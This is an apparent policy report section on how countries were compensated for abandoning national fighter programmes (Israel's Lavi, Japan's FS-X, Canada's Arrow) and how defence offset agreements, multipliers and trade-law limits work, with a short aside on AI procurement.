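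In *The Lavi Program* (1986), the US Department of Defense accepted that Israel needed the Lavi fighter and that the aircraft would probably perform as intended, but objected to the price. The department expected 300 Lavis to cost $20.6 billion to develop, build and operate, while Israel expected $14.7 billion. The department estimated that each aircraft would cost $22.1 million to build, while Israel estimated $14.5 million.

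GAO found mistakes in both estimates of the Lavi's price. Israel had left out costs that American accountants normally include, such as design changes during production, and correcting for these and for inflation raised its figure to nearly $17.4 million per aircraft. The Pentagon had overstated the aircraft's weight and the labour hours, and removing the costs that GAO questioned lowered its figure to $17.8 million. These corrections narrowed the gap between the estimates to about $400,000 per aircraft.

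Israel still couldn't afford the Lavi. In April 1985 its defence minister had capped spending on the project at an average of $550 million a year. All American military aid to Israel came to $1.8 billion a year at the time, and GAO expected the Lavi alone to need over $1 billion a year by 1990 and over $1.4 billion by 2000. Israeli officials told GAO they didn't intend to spend more of Israel's own money. They hoped Washington would be able to give more by the early 1990s.

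The Pentagon then worked out what Israel could have instead. Its study of December 1986 looked for options that would supply 300 aircraft within a fixed annual budget and give Israeli factories as much work as possible. It counted the work in hours:

| Option | Hours of work (millions) | Cost to build each aircraft ($ million) | Programme cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi | about 96 | 22.1 | 11.8 still to pay |
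| F-16 with Lavi electronics | 68–80 | 16.9 | 5.8 |
| Standard F-16 | 43–55 | 14.6 | 4.7 |
| Mix of F-15s and AV-8B Harriers | 40 | 27.6 and 21.4 | 8.2 |
| AV-8B Harrier | 39 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| F/A-18 | 31 | 27.1 | 9.5 |

The F-16 with Lavi electronics was a shrewd offer. On these figures, Israel would have kept between 71% and 83% of the work for about half of the remaining cost. But the Pentagon called its Lavi figure a rough estimate, and GAO thought the Pentagon had overstated the labour involved. If GAO was also right about the price, the Lavi would have cost only 5% more to build than the hybrid, and most of the saving would have come from not having to finish developing the Lavi and equip factories for it. The hours also don't show who did the designing, and an engineer who fits Israeli electronics into an American airframe learns more about electronics than about airframes.

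In 1987 pressure to cancel the Lavi grew from both Israel's military and Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Israel's armed forces urged the government to scrap the aircraft in May. The air force had come to prefer proven American aircraft, which would leave money for other weapons. In early July, the same newspaper relayed a Jerusalem Post report that Washington had offered the defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, 120 F-16s and other incentives to stop the project. Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon official who led the campaign against the Lavi, had by then spent much of two years investigating the project and negotiating with Israeli leaders, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Zakheim*, a review of his memoir.

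On 29 August, the evening before the cabinet voted, the American ambassador delivered a ten-point letter. Under it, Israel could reportedly use its existing aid to pay for cancelling Lavi contracts and convert up to $400 million of that aid a year into Israeli currency to spend at home. The State Department later confirmed that it had offered inducements, including the chance to help produce a new version of the F-16, according to JTA's *U.S. Pledges to Help Israel Find Alternative to Discontinued Lavi*. The foreign minister, Shimon Peres, added a domestic inducement of $100 million for Israel Aircraft Industries, the state company building the Lavi, to work on "future technologies".

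The cabinet voted 12 to 11 to cancel the Lavi, and the decisive abstention had little to do with compensation. The health minister, Shoshana Arbeli-Almoslino, had planned to support the aircraft, which would have produced a tie. JTA's *Cabinet Votes to Scrap Lavi* reported that she abstained under pressure from her party. The finance minister broke with his party to vote against the Lavi because he thought the economy couldn't bear the cost.

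Observers disagreed about why Israel cancelled the Lavi. The CIA, in *The Impact of Cancelling the Lavi on Israel's Aircraft Industry* (1987), attributed the decision to cost overruns but noted that most Israelis blamed American pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *The complex story of the Lavi* said Israel had cancelled the aircraft virtually on American insistence, and pointed out that Washington did not want a new competitor for its fighter exports. The Jerusalem Post's *Who shot down the Lavi*, a review of a history of the project, relayed the view that the Lavi would have had an easy time if it had survived until Caspar Weinberger left the Pentagon that November.

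This last view seems too hopeful, because any defence secretary would have faced a project that was about to absorb most of Israel's military aid. Cost and pressure are also hard to separate, since the Lavi was unaffordable because the United States, which was paying for it, refused to pay more. The inducements probably helped mainly by giving Peres a package that he could ask reluctant colleagues to accept, but the case for giving up the project was strong without them.

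Much of the compensation went towards closing contracts. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1989) found that Israel spent $430.5 million of American aid on the Lavi after deciding to end the programme. American companies received $218.4 million and Israeli companies $212.1 million. Of the total, $167.8 million funded continued work on related projects, including some of the Lavi's electronics and a demonstration aircraft, and the rest paid to close contracts.

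By October 1987 the CIA expected about 3,000 layoffs at Israel Aircraft Industries, and thought that other Israeli firms or the military would rehire many of these people. Supporters of the Lavi had warned that Israel would permanently lose more than 6,000 high-technology jobs. The company kept its full Lavi budget of about $200 million for that year, and the CIA reported that the government had promised it $100 million a year after that. Each engineer who lost a job would get about $55,000, or four years' salary. But the layoffs fell hardest on the division that designed airframes, and the CIA expected Israel's ability to design aircraft to decline. As many as 500 Lavi engineers had approached a South African company that was modifying Mirage fighters.

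Congress gave Israel the right to spend American military aid at home in the 1984 budget, to pay for the Lavi (GAO, *U.S. Military Aid Spent In-Country*, 1991). The scheme did not begin as compensation for the Lavi's cancellation, though people often describe it that way, including Simon (2026) in a brief for the Quincy Institute. After 1987 Congress kept and enlarged the scheme without tying it to any particular project, and it lasted for decades. By the 1990 budget year, Israel was spending $475 million a year this way, about a quarter of it on aircraft maintenance. GAO concluded that the scheme had become much like a cash transfer.

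This compensation cost Washington little, because it moved orders from American firms to Israeli ones without increasing Israel's total aid. Israeli officials admitted to GAO that they would have paid for some of the work anyway. The arrangement was nonetheless hard to end. Simon puts it at about 26% of an annual grant of $3.3 billion, or $867 million. The United States is only now phasing it out, under an agreement that runs to 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel*.

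### Japan's FS-X

Japan needed a replacement for the Mitsubishi F-1, a ground-attack and anti-ship fighter that it had designed itself in the 1970s. In 1985 the defence agency's research institute concluded that Japanese industry could design all of the new aircraft, known as the FS-X, except the engine. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted to build it, and the air force wanted a Japanese design because it needed an aircraft that could carry four heavy anti-ship missiles over long distances.

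American officials wanted Japan to buy or adapt an American fighter. They argued that a Japanese design would cost too much and work less well with American forces. Trade also played a large part. The United States had a trade deficit with Japan of more than $50 billion a year, and fighters were among the few advanced products it could easily sell there. In 1987 Congress was furious with Toshiba because one of its subsidiaries had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. That October, after talks between the two countries' defence ministers, Japan dropped the national design and chose to develop a version of the F-16.

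Work shares came after that decision, in a memorandum of November 1988 that made Mitsubishi the prime contractor and gave American firms between 35% and 45% of the development work, with Japan paying the whole bill. In exchange for giving up its own design, Japan got leadership of the project, most of the work and technical data on the F-16. The work share was an odd form of compensation, because Japanese firms would have had nearly all the work except the engine under a national project, and the share determined how much of that work they lost.

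Early in 1989 opposition came from the American side, as members of Congress and Commerce Department officials complained that the United States was giving Japan the technology to build a competing aircraft industry. The Pentagon and the State Department replied that Japan might otherwise go back to building its own fighter and buy little from America. Both sides assumed that Japan could build its own fighter if it wanted to, but they disagreed about whether helping with this one would make Japan more or less likely to do so next time.

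President Bush reopened the agreement, and in April 1989 Japan accepted that American firms would get about 40% of production as well and that the United States could use technology that Japanese firms developed for the aircraft. The US government also withheld critical computer code from the F-16's flight control system. Congress tried to add further conditions, but Bush vetoed them, and that September the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Many Japanese politicians and engineers felt that their country had already made a painful concession and was then forced to make another.

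The aircraft, now called the F-2, first flew in October 1995 and entered service in 2000. Development cost roughly twice the original estimate. Japan had planned to buy about 130 but bought 94, plus four prototypes, at around ¥12 billion each, several times the price of an ordinary F-16. The compromise did not produce a cheap aircraft, though a purely Japanese fighter might have cost even more, since Japan's early estimates were probably too low.

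It did keep Japanese engineers busy on difficult work. They designed a new, larger composite wing and built an advanced electronically steered radar. Because Washington had withheld its flight control code, they also wrote their own, and so Japan learned to do what the United States had wanted to keep to itself.

Cost was a weaker motive in Japan than in Israel. Japan could have paid for its own fighter, but its government gave way, mainly because it depended on the United States for defence and feared trade retaliation. Japan's reliance on an American engine made refusal even riskier. The work share made the decision acceptable to Mitsubishi and its supporters, but there is little sign that Japan would have chosen a modified F-16 just to get 60% of the work.

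### Canada's Avro Arrow

The Arrow was a large supersonic interceptor that Avro Canada designed in the 1950s to stop Soviet bombers crossing the Arctic. Canada had once considered buying 500 or more, but by March 1958, when the aircraft first flew, Canada expected to need only about 100. It was also paying for a new engine and, for a time, a new missile and fire control system. Intercontinental missiles seemed likely to replace bombers, and the United States, the only customer that could have lowered the price much, preferred its own interceptors.

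In September 1958 the prime minister, John Diefenbaker, postponed production of the Arrow and announced that Canada would acquire American Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles. On 20 February 1959 he cancelled the Arrow. He told parliament that 100 aircraft would cost about C$7.8 million each, on top of what the government had already spent. More than 14,000 people at Avro and its engine-making sister company lost their jobs that day, and thousands more later lost theirs at suppliers. The government then had the completed aircraft cut up for scrap.

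American officials promoted the Bomarc, and their refusal to buy the Arrow hurt it badly. But refusing to buy an aircraft is much milder pressure than threatening to cut aid or restrict trade. Though many Canadians still believe that Washington forced the decision to cancel the Arrow, Canada's own military chiefs had turned against buying it because it would have left too little money for most of the other equipment they wanted.

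Canada's compensation was access to the American defence market. Under the Defence Production Sharing Arrangements, which took effect in 1959, the United States waived import duties and its usual preference for American suppliers, so that Canadian firms could bid for many Pentagon contracts on the same terms as American firms. As with the F-35 later, Canadian firms had no guarantee of winning work. An agreement in 1963 opened some research and development work to them, and both governments aimed to keep their defence purchases from each other roughly in balance.

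Canada and the United States had been discussing production sharing since 1958, and Canadian ministers knew they needed something to replace the Arrow. The prospect of shared production may have made the cancellation easier, but it is very unlikely to have caused it, because a firm that had just lost a C$780 million order could not count on winning anything comparable in open competition. The new contracts also came too late for the people who lost their jobs in February 1959.

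Canada also found that it still needed interceptors. In 1961 it obtained 66 second-hand American F-101 Voodoos in return for taking over the running of radar stations that the United States had been paying for. Under the same deal, the Montreal firm Canadair built F-104 fighters for other NATO countries, mostly with American money. Factories that could build other companies' designs therefore recovered, and production sharing continues today. But Avro Canada closed in 1962, after some of its best engineers had left to work on NASA's first crewed spacecraft.

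### Who can still design a fighter

Canada has not designed a fighter since the Arrow, nor Israel since the Lavi. Both countries kept strong aerospace industries in other lines of work. Canadian firms did well in civil aircraft and engines. Israel applied what it had learned from the Lavi to radars, missiles, drones and electronics, which it could sell to air forces that flew other countries' aircraft. DeLoughry thought that experience from the Lavi had probably also contributed to Israel's first space launch, in 1988. Israel bought more F-16s and later the F-35.

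Japan returned to building its own fighters after it failed to buy the F-22, America's best air-superiority fighter, because Congress had banned its export. It flew a small stealth demonstrator, the X-2, in April 2016, and later decided to develop a new fighter under Japanese leadership. It still had engineers who had worked on the F-2, a starting point that Canada and Israel no longer had. By 2021 it planned to spend 5 trillion yen, then about $45 billion, on roughly 90 aircraft, according to *As Allies Design Fighter Aircraft, the United States Faces a Decision* (Burton, 2021). That is about $500 million each, far more than F-35s would have cost, which helps to explain why Japan merged its project with the British and Italian one in 2022.

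Britain and Italy never really stopped designing combat aircraft. Their engineers went from the Tornado to the Typhoon and then to GCAP, while also supplying parts for the F-35. Continuous design work seems to have mattered more for keeping that ability than the value of any country's contracts. Turkey shows that a country can also start late if it hires foreign help and uses a foreign engine. Boeing's Australian subsidiary designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft that first flew in 2021. It is the first combat aircraft designed in Australia in more than half a century, though an American company owns it.

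Burton, who works for Boeing, warned that American pressure on allies to give up their new fighters "would engender resentment and resistance, and would fail". He wanted Washington to share more technology with these projects, which would also create business for companies like his. He noted that American secrecy was pushing allies to develop their own fighters, since the United States had closed its next fighter programmes to them. The new American fighter, the Boeing F-47, still has no foreign partners, according to FlightGlobal. Britain, Italy and Japan therefore never had to choose between GCAP and a share of the work on America's next fighter, so it's hard to know which they would have chosen.

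## How offset agreements work

The F-35's partners agreed not to demand work as a condition of taking part. Customers never signed that agreement, so they can refuse to buy unless Lockheed Martin brings business to their country. Many buyers of other weapons also demand offsets like this. According to *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025), a doctoral thesis on American policy, about 80 countries have formal offset rules and as many as 50 more expect offsets without written rules. Governments often use a softer name, such as "industrial participation" in Finland and "industrial cooperation" in South Korea.

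### From tender to final credit

A buyer usually states its offset terms when it invites bids. It sets a threshold below which a contract carries no offset. Hobbs gives past thresholds of $1 million in Brazil and $305 million in India. South Korea can require offsets on contracts above $10 million, and the US trade office complained in 2025 that the country's policy favoured domestic technology, as Yang (2025) reported in *"Demands for Technology Transfer Are Unfair," Says Trade Barriers Report*.

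Above the threshold, the seller owes offsets worth a percentage of the contract's value. Most buyers ask for between 30% and 100%, and a few have asked for more than 200%. The figure depends partly on how badly the sellers want the order. In 1989 two American fighters, the F-16 and the F/A-18, were the last contenders for a South Korean contract, and Seoul raised its demand from 30% to 60%. The Pentagon then told both manufacturers that it would not support a sale with offsets above 30%.

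The seller proposes projects to meet the obligation, either in its bid or after signing. An offset authority in the buying country decides which projects count and how much credit each one earns. The simplest rule gives a dollar of credit for each dollar of local business. But a government that wants more of something, such as advanced technology or jobs in a poor region, can increase the credit for it with an offset multiplier. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) therefore separates a project's "actual value", before any multiplier, from its "credit value", which counts towards the obligation. Multipliers can also be below one, for projects the buyer will accept but doesn't much want. Hobbs found that multipliers had ranged from 0.1 in Norway to 20 in Finland.

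The seller then has several years to carry out the projects. It submits invoices and other evidence, which the authority checks before awarding credit. If the seller earns more credit than it owes, some countries let it "bank" the surplus for a later sale, and a few let it sell the surplus to another foreign company. Because banked credit counts towards the seller's next obligation, the next sale may bring the country less new work than the headline percentage implies.

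If the seller falls short, it normally pays a penalty based on the missing credit. India, for example, has charged 5% a year of whatever a seller failed to deliver on time. A seller may worry more about losing the next order. Many buyers do a poor job of checking whether sellers deliver. Transparency International U.S.'s *New Report Details Security Risks Related to Opaque Defense Contract Payments* (2024) rated the corruption risk from offsets as high or very high in seven importing countries, including Britain, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, partly because of weak monitoring or enforcement.

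South Korea had trouble enforcing part of its F-35 offset. Lockheed Martin had agreed to provide a military communications satellite, but in 2015, after South Korea had ordered the aircraft, the company threatened to default. American agencies mediated, and a SpaceX rocket launched the satellite in 2020. Blenheim Capital, a broker on the satellite deal, sued Lockheed Martin and Airbus and lost. The appeals court held that offset transactions were "exclusive to sovereigns" and outside its jurisdiction, according to the trade publication CTO Newsletter (2022). The decision concerned a broker's claim, not South Korea's rights, but it suggests that courts may be little help in offset disputes.

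### A $600 million obligation for $450 million

Suppose that a government buys aircraft for $1 billion and sets an obligation of 60%. The seller owes $600 million of credit. It offers a $50 million technology project in a field that the government wants to develop, and the government applies a multiplier of four:

$50 million × 4 = $200 million of credit

The seller has now met a third of its obligation by spending 5% of the contract's value. Suppose it earns the rest by buying parts from local firms, at a dollar of credit per dollar:

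| Project | Actual value ($ million) | Multiplier | Credit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology project | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Parts from local firms | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Total | 450 | | 600 |

The defence minister can announce a 60% offset while the seller spends 45% of the contract's value. With a multiplier of four on every project, the seller would have spent only $150 million, or 15%. Charles Wessner, an economist who testified to Congress in 2004, said there was "nothing more misleading than offset percentages". Obligations of 200% or 300% also depend on multipliers, since no company could stay in business if it gave back three times what it earned.

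The $450 million also overstates what the offset costs the seller, which would have to buy parts from somebody anyway. If the local firms charge 5% more than its usual suppliers, the $400 million order costs it about $19 million extra. If the technology project costs the full $50 million, the seller gives up about $69 million in total to earn $600 million of credit. The project may well cost less, because its value can include a licence for technology the seller already owns. The seller can also try to recover the cost in the price of the aircraft.

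A multiplier is a policy choice. It isn't necessarily dishonest, because the government may value the technology at four times its price, but the $200 million is not a measured value.

Multipliers also affect whether a penalty works. Suppose a seller is $100 million short of its required credit and the penalty is 10% of the shortfall, or $10 million. Closing the gap with another technology project would cost $25 million, so paying the penalty would be cheaper. Buying another $100 million of local parts would add only about $5 million to the seller's costs, so it would rather do that than pay the penalty, if local firms could make the parts. Sellers are therefore most likely to abandon the difficult technology projects, which tend to be the ones the government wanted most.

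### From aircraft parts to shrimp farms

A direct offset relates to the weapon in the contract. For example, a company that sells tanks might build a factory in the buying country to assemble them. An indirect offset can be almost anything else. Hobbs mentions training astronauts as part of a fighter deal and building a shrimp farm as part of a radar deal. In 2005, American agencies discussed a plan for Thailand to trade frozen chickens for F-16s, but it fell through.

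Countries define direct offsets differently. India counts some defence work as direct even if the work is unrelated to the weapon it is buying, while other governments call such work "semi-direct" or indirect. A country can therefore report a high share of direct offsets simply because its definition is broad.

The work takes several forms. In *subcontracting*, a local firm makes a part for the seller, as Marand does with F-35 tails in Australia. In *licensed production*, a local firm makes a whole product, or a large section of one, to the seller's design. American officials use that term for commercial arrangements with the manufacturer, and call much the same work *co-production* when it is done under an agreement between governments. In *technology transfer*, the seller provides drawings, software, research or technical help, which a local firm can use to develop its own products if the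 licence allows. In an *investment*, the seller puts money into a local company, often through a joint venture, and the investment may be unrelated to weapons.

A country that wants jobs can choose any of these, but one that wants to design its own aircraft needs technology transfer.

Poorer countries may have less choice between direct and indirect offsets. Spindel argues in *Defense offsets and political leverage* that direct offsets give a country influence over arms production only if it already has advanced manufacturing, which few countries do. The others have to take indirect offsets, which leave them with a marginal role in the industry. Her evidence is from India and Malaysia, and even India struggled to become a supplier that others depended on. If she is right, direct offsets are most useful to countries that are already fairly close to being able to build their own weapons.

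### The American figures

The best public data on offsets come from the United States. American companies must report each new offset agreement worth more than $5 million, and each project for which they claim at least $250,000 of credit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). The bureau publishes totals and keeps each company's figures confidential.

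The table covers four years of new agreements, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2013), its *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2015), and the March 2016 and December 2016 editions of the same report:

| Year | New agreements | Value of offsets ($ billion) | Value of the sales ($ billion) | Offsets as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 43 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 40.4% |
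| 2013 | 67 | 5.0 | about 9.5 | 52.9% |
| 2014 | 50 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 59.5% |
| 2015 | 38 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 38.9% |

Over the four years, companies promised offsets worth about 47% of the value of the sales that included them. The obligation in the worked example is therefore somewhat high but not unusual. The totals vary widely from year to year because a few large orders can make up most of a year's total.

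The multiplier of four is much less typical. In 2013, companies received $3.5 billion of credit for projects with an actual value of $3.1 billion, an average multiplier of about 1.13. Averages in the 1990s were also low, at 1.14 for buyers in the Middle East and Africa and 1.01 for those in the Americas. Most offset work evidently earns credit at or near its actual value, and only a small part gets a large multiplier. The gap between spending and what the seller actually gives up is probably much larger than the gap between credit and spending, but the bureau's totals don't measure it.

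About three-fifths of the offset work that companies reported in the two decades after 1993 was indirect, meaning it was unrelated to the American weapons being sold.

These figures are old. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* page lists annual reports up to the twenty-eighth, from May 2024, and arms sales have grown considerably since 2015. Transparency International estimated that American companies would provide between $36.5 billion and $52.4 billion in offsets for the 2021 and 2022 financial years combined, and projected a world total of $371 billion for 2021 to 2025. The wide American range suggests how uncertain these estimates are.

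### Why Washington will not guarantee offsets

When Switzerland bought F-5 fighters in 1975, the Pentagon guaranteed the offset by co-signing the manufacturers' promise of work for Switzerland. A subcontractor went bankrupt, which put the US government in default, and the Pentagon had to buy Swiss goods and ask other departments to do the same. In 1978 the deputy defence secretary, Charles Duncan, ordered the Pentagon not to enter such agreements unless a sale was important to national security and could not be completed any other way.

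President George H. W. Bush extended the policy to the whole executive branch in 1990, and Congress put it into law in 1992. No federal agency may encourage an offset, enter into one or commit an American company to one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American policy treats offsets as economically inefficient, and agencies may not help companies fulfil them. But the president can approve exceptions. Hobbs studied sales to the United Arab Emirates, Poland and India and found that officials had sometimes encouraged offsets, though the evidence was stronger in some cases than in others. He thinks presidents encourage them mainly when a foreign competitor might otherwise win an important contract.

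Congress also limited what companies could do at the expense of other American firms. When Finland bought 64 F/A-18s in the 1990s, Northrop met part of its obligation by subsidising sales of Finnish papermaking machinery in the United States. Beloit, a Wisconsin manufacturer, had to cut its prices to compete. Russ Feingold, one of the state's senators, won a ban on such "incentive payments" in 1994.

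An F-35 customer therefore buys the aircraft from the US government, through Foreign Military Sales, but Lockheed Martin and the engine maker owe the offset. The government doesn't promise that the offset work will arrive, but it can block some of it by refusing export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises exporters to consult the government before they offer controlled technology.

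### European and world trade law

European Union law bars member states from favouring their own firms when they buy goods and services, which is what an offset does. The 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a government require the winning bidder to subcontract up to 30% of a contract, but the bidder must choose subcontractors by competition and may not restrict them to one country. The directive exempts purchases from another government, including F-35s sold through Foreign Military Sales, but the EU treaties still apply to them.

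EU governments that want offsets usually rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows a state to take measures in the arms trade that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, provided they don't distort competition in civilian goods. The European Commission considers that a government might justify an offset that keeps a vital repair facility open, but not one that helps sell papermaking machinery. Article 346 therefore pushes EU members towards direct offsets and other military work.

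The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement prohibits its members from seeking, considering or enforcing offsets in the purchases it covers. These include demands for local content, technology licences and investment. But the agreement covers only the public bodies, goods and services that each member has listed, and developing countries can negotiate temporary exceptions. It also exempts arms and other purchases that are indispensable for national security. Many WTO members, including India, have not joined it.

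This agreement would matter most if governments bought AI as a service. Suppose a health ministry subscribes to a foreign AI model on condition that the supplier builds a data centre in the country. The agreement prohibits that offset if the country's list covers both the ministry and the service. A defence ministry that bought the same model for military planning could probably use the security exception. EU law would treat the two purchases differently too, because a model that answers patients' questions is hard to describe as a weapon. The American policy concerns defence sales, so it would affect military AI systems but not the health ministry's subscription.

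The procurement rules apply to purchases, so a treaty that gave a country a data centre in return for not developing frontier AI would probably fall outside them unless the country also had to buy the product.

### Switzerland, Finland and Belgium

Switzerland set the most demanding terms of the three. When it chose the F-35 in 2021, it required offsets worth 60% of the contract, one third of them direct and the rest indirect work for industries relevant to Swiss security. It planned for 65% of the business to go to the German-speaking part of the country, 30% to the French-speaking part and 5% to the Italian-speaking part. Switzerland ordered 36 aircraft but has since decided to buy fewer. Because the offset obligation is a percentage of the contract, it falls if the value of the purchase falls.

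Switzerland chose the F-35 even though a rival offered Swiss firms better direct offsets. Direct offsets counted for 10% of the evaluation, while the aircraft's effectiveness counted for 55%. The F-35 came first on effectiveness, support and cooperation between the two governments.

Finland, which ordered 64 F-35s after a competition that also ended in 2021, required industrial participation worth at least 30% of the contract. Bidders had to meet this requirement, but exceeding it would not help them win, because the final choice depended on military capability. Finnish firms will build forward fuselages for other countries' F-35s as well as Finland's own, and will assemble engines. The government wanted industry to be able to keep the aircraft flying in a crisis. That aim fits the European security exception much better than selling papermaking machinery did.

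Before choosing 34 F-35s in 2018, Belgium invited bidders to propose cooperation related to its essential security interests, wording that closely follows Article 346. This was legally safer than a conventional offset, but because Belgium set no fixed percentage to measure the work against, it had a weaker claim if the work disappointed.

None of the three countries had a national fighter project to abandon. They used offsets to get more from a foreign purchase they would have made anyway. In Switzerland and Finland, the design of the competition limited the influence of industrial work on the choice of aircraft.

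### South Korea's fighter and the four refusals

South Korea did have a fighter project, the KF-21, then known as KF-X. When the country ordered 40 F-35s in 2014, the offset was to include technical help from Lockheed Martin for the Korean aircraft, as well as the satellite.

The four technologies that Washington refused to license, in April 2015, concerned how to integrate important sensors and electronic equipment into the aircraft:

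- an electronically steered radar, which can redirect its beam without moving the antenna
- an infrared search and track system, which finds other aircraft by their heat
- an optical targeting pod
- a radio-frequency jammer

The refusals became public that September and caused a political row in Seoul. In October, South Korea's defence minister, Han Min-koo, asked his American counterpart, Ashton Carter, to reconsider, but Carter said no. In December, the United States agreed in principle to transfer the other 21 technologies.

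South Korea then developed the missing systems itself, with some foreign help. Its defence research agency and the firm Hanwha Systems built the radar, and the KF-21 first flew in July 2022. As with Japan's F-2, local engineers learned the skills because the United States had refused to share them. The KF-21 still uses an American engine, as does Turkey's Kaan.

Lockheed Martin and the US government had different interests in this deal. *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets* (Flamm, 1999) uses a hypothetical licence to Japan to explain the problem. A company might accept $800 million for technology that had cost American taxpayers $4 billion, if it expected to lose less than $800 million in future sales to Japanese competitors. It has no reason to count the sales that other American companies might also lose. Companies competing for a large order will therefore tend to promise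 more technology than their government wants to release.

Sharing technology is a risky way to reward a country for not building its own fighter. A country close to building one will value design knowledge far more than another contract for parts, but that knowledge also makes its own fighter more likely to succeed. The seller's government can restrict how the country uses the knowledge, as the Pentagon does with F-35 data, though the restrictions make the offer less attractive to the country the seller most needs to persuade.

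Flamm also suggested a bargain that would avoid part of this problem. The few states able to develop the most advanced weapons might agree to limit exports to other countries, perhaps in exchange for industrial and technological cooperation that sustained their essential defence industries. He thought the experiment was worth trying but did not claim to know where it would lead. These states would restrain their exports but keep the ability to build weapons, a much smaller concession than giving up the weapons project itself.

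## Whether the work repays its cost

A contract's value measures what a country's firms have sold, which is usually far more than the country gains. The net gain is often small and sometimes negative.

### From contract value to net gain

The sum looks like this:

Net gain = additional value added + lasting skills − higher price − contribution − administration

*Value added* is the value of a contract minus what the firm buys from others, so it consists mainly of wages and profit. Only part of it is additional, because the same people and machines would have produced something without the contract. The government's costs are any premium it pays over the weapon's ordinary price, its payment into the programme, and the expense of running the scheme.

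Suppose a country's firms win contracts worth $1,000 million. They spend $600 million on imported metal, electronics and tools, which leaves $400 million of value added. The same people and machines would have produced $320 million of value added in other work, so the additional value is $80 million. If the skills workers learn are worth another $40 million later, the country gains $120 million. In return, the government pays $40 million extra for the aircraft, contributes $50 million to the programme and spends $10 million on officials and auditors. The net gain is $20 million, or 2% of the announced contract value.

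The result depends heavily on what the workers would have done otherwise. If they would have produced $360 million elsewhere, the country loses $20 million. If the factory is in a town with high unemployment and they would have produced only $200 million, the country gains $140 million. Work shares and offsets are therefore easier to defend in a slump than in a tight labour market. The case is weaker for engineers who can build stealth fighter parts, because they tend to be in demand.

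*Het betere werk* (2012), by the Dutch research institute SEO Economisch Onderzoek, came to a similar view of the F-35. It forecast tens of billions of euros in turnover for Dutch firms but no long-run effect on employment, because the workers would come from other jobs. It did expect those workers to become more productive and the aircraft industry more innovative. On this reasoning, if an engineer leaves a job that adds €80,000 a year to the economy for one that adds €90,000, the gain is €10,000 a year, and ministers who count the full €90,000 are claiming nine times the actual benefit.

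### What the reviews of offsets found

Brauer and Dunne's *Arms Trade Offsets and Development* (2005) reviewed the research on offsets and found "virtually no case" in which they had clearly left a country's economy better off after costs. The two economists had already edited a book with more than a dozen case studies from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The 2005 review concluded that deals with offsets generally cost more than buying off the shelf, create few new or lasting jobs and, with very few exceptions, transfer little technology, even to the arms industry. Their *Arms Trade Offsets* (2009) reached the same conclusions.

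Success here means a clear net benefit to the whole economy. That is the right standard for a government that promises development, but it is demanding. A repair workshop that lost money every year would fail this test even if it kept fighters flying in a war.

The evidence is also thinner than the firm conclusions suggest. Governments and sellers keep most offset contracts secret, so researchers can study only the deals they find out about, which may be unusually good or bad. They also can't compare the same purchase with and without an offset, because no country buys the same aircraft both ways. The finding about cost is probably the most reliable, since a seller that has to use second-choice suppliers will try to recover the extra cost. The Dutch economics minister gave a rare official estimate of this effect in the Tweede Kamer's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2009), a letter to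 the lower house of parliament. The Netherlands normally demands offsets worth the full value of an order, and she wrote that sellers usually pass on the cost of arranging them. She thought avoiding a conventional offset on the F-35 would save about €100 million.

### Countries that made it work

South Korea is probably the best example of offsets working. Its firms assembled American F-5s in the 1980s and F-16s in the 1990s, and under the F-16 deal Lockheed Martin helped develop a Korean jet trainer, the T-50. The T-50 first flew in 2002, and South Korea has since exported it and its armed versions to several countries. The offset gave Korean firms design experience that they lacked and were ready to use. But the Korean government paid most of the development cost itself, and the country already had large car, shipbuilding and electronics industries.

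Singapore set up state-owned arms companies in the late 1960s and gave them steady work maintaining its own forces' equipment. By the 1980s they could fit new engines and electronics to old American A-4 attack jets, and their successor now maintains airliners for customers around the world. Singapore never tried to build a fighter, so it could concentrate on work that a small country can do well.

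Finnish workers assembled 57 of the 64 F/A-18s that Finland bought in the 1990s. Finland had been building aircraft since the 1920s and had recently assembled British Hawk trainers. Local assembly is rarely the cheapest way to buy a jet, but the Finns learned to repair and upgrade their fighters without sending them abroad, which matters a lot to a country that shares a long border with Russia.

All three countries had capable firms and a government willing to keep paying them after the foreign seller's obligation ended. Offsets can speed up this kind of industrial policy, but there is little evidence that they can replace it.

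### India, Malaysia and the supply network

Governments may also want work for the influence it brings. Spindel argues that a buyer gains some power over the seller if a local firm makes a part that the seller cannot easily get elsewhere. Her example is Germany, which stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. German firms make parts of the Eurofighter Typhoon, so Britain could not complete its Typhoon sales to the Saudis.

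Malaysia has mostly chosen indirect offsets, which give it no such hold. It asks for offsets worth 100% of any contract above about $15.8 million, and between 2010 and 2020 it obtained offset obligations of $6.72 billion on contracts worth $10.34 billion. Sellers have supported green technology and healthcare, and a British arms company sponsored a postgraduate programme in cyber security, which may well have benefited students. But an earlier study that Spindel cites found that nearly 40% of the firms receiving offsets still relied on foreign technology, parts and machinery. Most projects involved simple metalwork or manufacturing to other companies' drawings.

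India wanted work that would make other countries depend on it. It gave extra offset credit for technology transfer, and in 2020 it stopped counting civil infrastructure as an offset. Lockheed Martin once offered to make India the only producer of its newest F-16s, with a veto over sales to countries such as Pakistan. The two sides disagreed about technology transfer, and American officials doubted whether Indian factories could build the aircraft. By March 2023 the plan had shrunk to a preliminary agreement for the Indian firm Tata to make 29 sets of fighter wings. India was the world's largest arms importer in 2019–2023 but was not among the 25 largest exporters.

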